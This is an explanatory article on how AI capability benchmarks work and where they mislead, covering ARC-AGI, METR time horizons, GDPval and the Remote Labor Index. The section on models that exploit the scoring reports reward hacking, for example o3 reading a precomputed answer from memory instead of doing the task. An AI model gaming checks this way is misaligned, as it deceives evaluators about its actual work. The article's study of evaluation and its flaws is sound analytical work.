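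Rating so much text by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models instead. In *North Small Translate* (2026), for instance, Cohere used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The choice of judge can determine where human translators rank. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that gave human translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the field, and corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3. Its developers suggested that it might reward polish or might penalise translators for moving away from the structure of the source, and said that only human judgments could settle which. A company relying on such a judge could report that its system had overtaken human translators even where human raters put those translators first. The 2026 ratings include no direct comparison with a professional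 for the ten language pairs that had no human entry.

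## The ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks

Translation systems train on huge amounts of text, much of it written by human translators, so a system that matches a professional may still fail at a task it has never practised. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued more generally that with enough practice data or hand-written rules, engineers can get a machine to almost any level of skill at a single task, as IBM did with chess. He therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two people who have never played anything similar reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten minutes and the other after ten hours, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

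Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1 (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule, such as "loose squares fall to the bottom", turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says that solvers need only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another.

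The foundation tries to stop developers from getting a high score through practice or brute force. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless. The official puzzles are secret. Competition entries run offline on a fully private set, while commercial models, which run on their makers' servers, get a "semi-private" set that has a small risk of leaking. The foundation also limits spending. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, competition entries may spend up to $50 on computing for 120 puzzles, and the public ranking shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. For the later versions, the foundation had members of the public try every puzzle, so that nobody could blame a machine's failure on an impossible test.

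### Versions 1 and 2

Language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), put OpenAI's GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. Specialised systems did better. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-made operations. During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, well short of the 85% needed for the grand prize (ARC Prize, 2024).

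In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the $10,000 limit. With 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5%. That exceeded the 85% required for the grand prize, but o3 did not qualify because it was neither efficient nor open-source. ARC Prize repeated these requirements in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

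Besides the cost, people argued about how much o3's score owed to practice. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company had tested a version without that training. Sceptics pointed out that earlier models had not been trained this way, so the jump might partly reflect practice. OpenAI staff replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that they had not made a special version for the test. The rules allowed the training, since the public set exists for that purpose. But Chollet's definition takes experience into account, and a model that has studied hundreds of these puzzles has far more experience than a person seeing one for the first time. The result was strong evidence that language models had gained a new ability, but weaker evidence that they had human-like efficiency.

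In 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's smaller o4-mini at high effort on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model returned answers to only 29 of them and got 89% of those right. The foundation asked people not to report the 89% figure, because the puzzles the model answered were probably the easier ones. With the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would have been about 26%.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but rules that take more steps to work out. An average puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The best competition entry that year solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial models, with far more computing power, were already well ahead. The start-up Poetiq reported 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for under $8 a puzzle, according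 to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). When the third version came out in March 2026, The Decoder described both earlier ones as effectively saturated.

The foundation suspects that practice was partly responsible. A developer can prepare a model for the secret puzzles without seeing them. The model can invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, until hardly any rule in the secret set is new to it. As evidence, the foundation cites a run of Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours, yet in its reasoning the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. Gemini had evidently seen ARC puzzles before. That doesn't establish how much of its score came from practice, and the foundation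 leaves open whether any such practice was deliberate.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, the first of which serves as a tutorial. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes like those that helped AlphaStar are no advantage.

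The foundation set up its own studio to design the games. It rejected any level that random button-pressing would win more than once in 10,000 tries, apparently with some leniency for tutorial levels. Only 25 games are public. The other 110, split evenly between semi-private and fully private sets, are harder and deliberately different in kind, so practising on the public games should help much less than practising on the earlier public puzzles did.

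To measure human performance, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. In 90-minute sessions, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for taking part and $5 for each game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of its roughly ten testers completed every level without having seen the game before.

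This is the basis for the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. The claim is true but easy to misread, because no single person solved them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each public game, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, while two of 14 solved one of the hardest.

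The two-person rule also lets in some games that most people can't solve. If only one person in ten could solve a game, a panel of ten would still include at least two solvers about a quarter of the time. The selection favours people, because the foundation revised or discarded games that people failed but made no such allowance for machines. That is legitimate in a test meant to find things people can do and machines can't, as long as nobody treats the gap between human and machine scores as a measure of overall ability.

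### Scoring by the number of moves

Solving a game isn't enough for a full score. The player also has to learn it quickly, which the foundation measures by counting moves, including those spent finding out how the game works. Under the original rule, the score for a completed level was:

(human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The 1% score can no longer occur in official runs, because the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions and gives it zero for the level.

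Later levels have more weight. In a six-level game, the first level counts for 1/21 of the score and the sixth for 6/21. A model that completed only the first level, a tutorial, in twice as many moves as the human reference would get 25% of 1/21, or about 1.2%. A model that scores below 1% could therefore still have completed an occasional tutorial level.

The "human actions" figure for each level was at first the number taken by the second-best of about ten first-time players. This baseline was so demanding that if the second-best player took 10 actions, somebody who took 15 would score only 44%. It also rewarded luck. After nearly a million scorecards had been submitted on the public games, the foundation noticed a level where one early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. A player could also easily beat the baseline on every level but one and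 still finish below 100%, because the cap kept the good levels from making up for the bad one.

In April 2026 the foundation replaced the second-best player with the median as the baseline and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. (The foundation's explanations give 115%, but the formula in its paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow about 132%.) The score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. Suppose a player takes half as many moves as the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game and 25% more on the last. That player would score 90% under the old cap and 100% under the new one. The change seems fairer to a player who is generally better than the baseline, but it weakens the meaning of a perfect score. The foundation explains 100% as matching or beating the median on every level, but a system can now score 100% while doing worse than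 the median on a level or two.

The median also leaves out testers who didn't complete the level. If only two people completed it, the slower of the two sets the standard. Levels with so few finishers tend to be the late ones, which carry the most weight. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because most attempts ended in failure. If that is right, a model scoring 50% does about as well as an ordinary tester, although charts with a human line at 100% make it look only half as good.

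The scoring favours machines in one respect. It counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one, while testers had about 20 minutes per game. The testers also had no reason to limit their moves, because the foundation paid them for solving games and didn't tell them how it would score the games. The models weren't told either, but people might have needed fewer moves if they had been asked to limit them.

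### Two settings and a threefold gain

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the official ranking with 0.50%, ahead of models from Google (0.40%), OpenAI (0.20%) and xAI (0.10%). The foundation tested every model with the same short prompt and without tools or a harness. It feared that scores achieved with a clever harness would reflect the intelligence of whoever built it, much as Koza worried about how much of a design came from the engineers.

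Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and the foundation then tested it on games the researchers hadn't seen. With the harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. But neither game was among the three the harness was built for, so it appears to have carried over to TR87. The failure on BP35 may have had more to do with difficulty than with novelty, since only two of 14 people solved that game, compared with six of 12 for TR87.

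By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the semi-private set. OpenAI found this suspiciously low for a model that had beaten a Pokémon game and solved an open problem in mathematics, and it published an explanation on 29 July. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

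The foundation had earlier studied 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the faults it found. Some of them may have occurred because the models did not retain their plans from one step to the next.

Chollet largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes harnesses built for the benchmark, which are still not allowed, from general settings that any customer can use. He says that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he can accept that if the settings and costs are clearly reported. OpenAI's headline comparison of its 38.3% with the 30.2% recently scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was less convincing. OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public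 games, while Opus 5's appears to come from the semi-private set, where Sol had scored 7.8%.

Scores on the public games are a poor guide in any case. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. They reported a score of 98.98% with two Claude models. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with the second and kept the higher score. This raises the total, just as submitting several versions of a model does on Chatbot Arena. The foundation doesn't report public-set scores on its official ranking. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

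### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the foundation reported the model's results under two sets of conditions. The first, which it now called the Standard harness, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second, the "Provider Adapter", keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private set and the cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort.

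| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The most quoted figure, 99.9%, is the best of six runs with the adapter, but the average is 98.3%, so the choice of run made little difference. The choice of harness mattered far more. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including one by her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it. A fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, which gives Astra 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

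Her title goes too far, however, because the high score needed both a better model and a harness that gave it memory. Much the same settings had brought Sol only to 38.3%, even on the easier games. Astra scored over 96% with the adapter at every level of effort, and even without it scored eight times as high as Sol.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no private reasoning (35.2%, the "none" row) than with a little (17.5%). This is probably because a model without private reasoning works through the puzzle in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas private reasoning is lost after each move. If so, the Standard score depends partly on whether a model reasons in its visible reply or in private.

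With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A margin that large suggests the result didn't depend on April's switch to an easier baseline. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need more exploration than people even in games they solved.

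### Hidden ability or a looser test?

The case for hidden ability is that the adapter lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, as the human testers could, without adding hints about the games, a strategy or tools for analysing the grid. If the aim is to compare people and machines under similar conditions, a model with a working memory is a better match for a person than one that has to rely on notes. On this argument, the original score of 62.7%, which rose to 99.9% with the adapter, understated the model's ability. Safety testing faces the same problem of eliciting a model's full ability.

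The foundation has a reasonable case for keeping the stricter test too. It argues that a future AGI should manage with notes it writes itself. The Standard harness also treats every company's model alike, while the adapter differs between providers and preserves reasoning that the foundation cannot read. A company could also adjust its memory features with games like these in mind, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the change was as general as Chollet requires.

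The two conditions rank the models differently. The Standard scores for the later models in this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Their higher scores come from ARC Prize's published results table, which doesn't give the harness for each entry. Claude's higher score presumably also comes from an adapter.

| Model | With adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
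| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

With adapters, the three models score nearly the same and the test is saturated, but under the Standard harness they are more than 30 points apart, with Claude in the lead. The Standard harness still helps show which model keeps the best notes. The adapter results are better evidence of whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, which is the question ARC-AGI-3 was built to answer. The dispute therefore mostly revealed ability the models already had, though it made the test less uniform. The foundation now reports both scores with their costs, which was the right response.

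### How well the defences held

The defences did not prevent rapid saturation. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about one, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months.

Cheap, purpose-built systems also caught up. The foundation released the results of its 2026 competitions on 4 December, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, up from the previous winner's 24%. Because this was the contest's last year, the foundation had already decided to award the grand prize to the top score (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets out the rules). Chen would also have won it under the old rule. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. It had won a trial contest in August 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3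 remains unclaimed.

The defences worked better against gaming. Secret puzzles stopped anyone from memorising the answers, and an offline system that scores 91% on puzzles its maker has never seen has learned to solve that kind of puzzle. But secrecy could not stop developers from training systems on close imitations, which was the weakness of the first two versions. In the third, the private games are unlike the public ones, but a company could still invent thousands of small games that come without instructions and train a model on those. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI did so for Astra. However, the foundation cannot inspect a company's training data, so it can't know how much experience a model had before it first encountered a game, which is half of what one needs to know under Chollet's definition.

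The spending limit held in the competitions but not for commercial models. In July the ARC-AGI-3 ranking still carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run, though all twelve of Astra's published runs cost more. The 99.9% run cost an average of about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra used fewer moves than people but cost far more, and the official score counts only moves.

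Astra also met the paper's condition for beating the benchmark, at least on the semi-private games, by matching human efficiency on games that were new to it. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite goal. It had said at launch that a saturated benchmark would not prove AGI, but in the spring it had presented its human data as "the receipt" for the statement that AGI did not yet exist. The two positions are consistent if success on the games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. They also mean that no ARC-AGI score can show that a machine is AGI. The foundation describes the gap it measures as a moving target, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

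## Task length and paid work as measures

A high ARC-AGI-3 score shows that a machine can learn a small game as efficiently as a person, which is of limited use to an employer who wants to hand over a programming job or a set of building plans. Three measures from 2025 are based on professional work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's reports, spreadsheets and slides with those of another professional. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do. All three compare machines with skilled people, yet the same model can look fairly close to professional standard on one and almost useless on another.

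### From working time to a horizon

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, so they cannot show progress over a long period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time as a scale meant to cover both GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and the best models of 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time.

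METR assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Inferring how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trades run up to 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR hired professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they could. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.

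Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Where a task had a graded score, METR set a pass mark to represent human performance and counted each run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. *h* and β take the values that best fit the successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so *p* is 50%.

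Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is two hours halved 2.3 times, or about 24 minutes. GPT-5 had similar horizons, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

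Even an 80% success rate is low for a job where mistakes have serious consequences. The logistic curve in the example puts the 99% horizon at 36 seconds, but that figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests a different curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) has a constant risk of failing in each minute of the task, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. A half-life of two hours would mean an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 104 seconds, nearly three times the logistic figure. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

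The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as the time a model can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% success rate across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

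### Whose two hours?

The people METR timed had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they lacked the background knowledge an employee has. On a few real problems from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, while the maintainers' times made the models look too capable. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

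The task lengths are uncertain. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR ignored the failures when calculating lengths and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no usable timing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. This is plausible because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of a task that half the people fail.

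Another correction has the opposite effect. Errors in the task lengths make the fitted curve too flat, and if a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. A METR note of March 2026 suggests that correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The growth rate is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. Between 2019 and early 2025, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too, for instance if METR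 gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Even if human times were measured perfectly, the same proportional increase in time would not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each task was for 26 AI models and compared this with the human times. For tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, human time barely predicted difficulty for the models. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

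### When the long tasks run out

A horizon is only meaningful if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about five hours to more than 60. Because the suite has so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the estimate. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, although METR thought the model's high scores on the public tasks were legitimate.

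In May METR added a warning to its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 went further. METR tried the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on its ability. For the next version, METR's September 2026 summary rested primarily on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own. In November METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) called that model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, again partly on the company's information. Anthropic could edit the text of both later summaries before METR signed off on them. (In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found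 most informative.)

METR published a new suite with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. In the accompanying article, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do work that takes a person about a week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

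The longer tasks solved part of the problem, but the open-ended ones created another because a computer cannot score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR still rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below" it a year earlier, so an evaluation evidently did not have to be useful to METR's staff to meet the bar. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish. METR can again measure progress on long tasks with checkable answers, but it has no comparable measure for work that depends on judgment.

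### Models that exploit the scoring

Automatic scoring lets METR run each model about a thousand times, but it also lets a model satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. In June 2025 METR described a run in which o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned that. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and in less than 1% of its runs on the more varied tasks that made up most of the suite.

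METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the score. This is a sensible defence, but it makes an apparently automatic result depend on what those people consider cheating. It can be hard to tell a clever shortcut from a hack, and a developer scoring its own model could settle the doubtful cases in its own favour.

A company could also raise its model's horizon without breaking any rule. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only about six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests, and that METR's public documentation describes what the tasks involve. Training a model on similar contests could lengthen its horizon with little improvement elsewhere. The post gives no evidence that anyone did this, but it would be hard to detect because companies have good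 commercial reasons to train models on cybersecurity anyway.

### GDPval and the professionals

Most jobs produce work that a program cannot grade. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and mechanical engineers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work and supplied their own finished versions. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

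A second professional from the same occupation then reads the request and two unlabelled answers, one from the first professional and one from a model. This grader picks the better answer or calls a tie. Hiding the labels guards against prejudice for or against machines, though a model's style or formatting can still reveal which answer it wrote. Blinding also doesn't remove differences of taste, and any two graders agreed on only 71% of the comparisons.

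The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI published the test even though a competitor's model came first, which is a sign of good faith.

Counting ties as successes can make a model look better than the people it is compared with, even when the two are equal. Suppose the model wins 35 of 100 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 30. Its makers can say it matched or beat professionals 65% of the time, but the professionals also matched or beat the model 65% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives both sides 50%, which describes the result better.

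In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. Its more detailed results showed outright wins in about 50%, ties in about 21% and losses in 29%. The model won far more often than it lost, but splitting ties evenly would lower its score to about 60%. Counting ties as successes made little difference for GPT-5, because graders had called only about 3% of its comparisons a tie. Part of the apparent progress between the two models therefore came from a sharp rise in ties. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83% wins or ties for GPT-5.4.

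OpenAI chose the tasks, hired the writers and graders, and decided how to report ties, and it sells some of the models tested. It limited its own freedom by choosing occupations using public wage statistics and by releasing part of the test. But outsiders can't easily repeat the human grading, which requires paying professionals from 44 occupations. OpenAI offers a free automated grader, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, not much less often than they agreed with one another. Such a grader can still be biased in the same direction across all its verdicts, as the AI judge of translations was when it ranked human translators in the middle of the field.

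Developers can also improve a score without changing the model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that results improved with more reasoning, more background information and better software around the model. When they told GPT-5 to check how its files looked before submitting them, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. Like the memory settings on ARC-AGI-3, this is legitimate elicitation as long as every model in a comparison gets the same treatment.

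### The Remote Labor Index

Each GDPval task comes with the information needed to complete it, and the answer is usually a document. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted tasks closer to actual commissions. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients. The projects include animations, architectural plans, video games and edited audio. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost about $630, although half had taken less than 12 hours and cost $200 or less.

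An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as files that would not open, videos much shorter than the client had ordered, or drawings that did not match one another.

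When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about six points, so luck cannot explain a 20-point lead. The index leaves out projects that require discussion with the client and counts every project equally whatever its price, so the score does not show that the model could take over 41% of freelance work. Weighting by price would have changed the 2025 result for Manus, which completed projects worth about $1,700 out of a total of $144,000, or 1.2%.

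As in GDPval, a tie is enough to pass. Passing is harder, however, because a client may reject the whole project over one bad component. An agent that produces nine good drawings and one unusable drawing gets no credit for the good ones.

### Why the measures disagree

All three measures included GPT-5 in 2025, so its results show how far they can differ.

| | METR's time horizon | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
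|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 1 second to 30 hours | About 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average, median under 12 |
| What the model hands in | Mostly code or a short answer | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Whatever the client ordered, including video and 3D models |
| Judge | A computer program | A professional in the same occupation | Evaluators standing in for the client |
| Pass mark | A human-level score | At least as good as one professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work |
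| GPT-5's result | 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% | 38.8% | 1.7% |

Task length only partly explains these results. GPT-5's two horizons imply that its log-odds of success fall by about 0.56 with each doubling of task length. That curve predicts success on about 29% of seven-hour tasks and 21% of tasks as long as the median freelance project. GPT-5 did better than predicted on GDPval and far worse on the Remote Labor Index, where it scored 1.7%. METR fitted the curve to software tasks, so this is only a rough check. Still, something other than length must account for most of the gap between 21% and 1.7%.

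File formats are a large part of the reason. A language model writes code and text directly, but to edit a video or build a 3D model it has to operate other software and check visually that the result looks right. Models did this poorly in 2025. Fable 5.2's much higher score presumably comes partly from better handling of such tools, as well as any improvement in reasoning.

The clarity of the task matters too. METR's original tasks were self-contained, with definite criteria for success, because a program had to score them. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that real work often depends on other tasks and other people, and that sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones, even after allowing for length. But the models were improving at about the same rate on the messier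 tasks as on the less messy ones.

The same work can pass or fail depending on how it is judged. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make 18 changes to real software projects. The code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff read the submissions and judged none ready to use as it stood. The code often worked but lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own.

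More recent evidence from inside companies supports the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on how well their models do employees' own tasks. For the same models at 80% reliability, he puts the METR-style horizon at 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. His numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

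The title of Naam's article is too strong. He estimated his long horizons from an index of many benchmarks, and METR did not measure them. Some tasks that employees set may also be impossible, an objection he discusses. The biggest difficulty is the choice of people whose working time defines a task's length. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own staff would need, the difference between contractors and maintainers, a factor of 5 to 18 in METR's experiment, could explain much of the gap. But even a factor of 18 would leave the internal horizons somewhat shorter, and messier tasks are a plausible reason.

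Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall at the research institute Epoch AI. She tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, on work the institute's staff do, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. An employer who knows the work well is probably a stricter judge than a stranger comparing two finished documents, and that strictness is reasonable if the question is whether the model can replace the employee.

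### Room for selection

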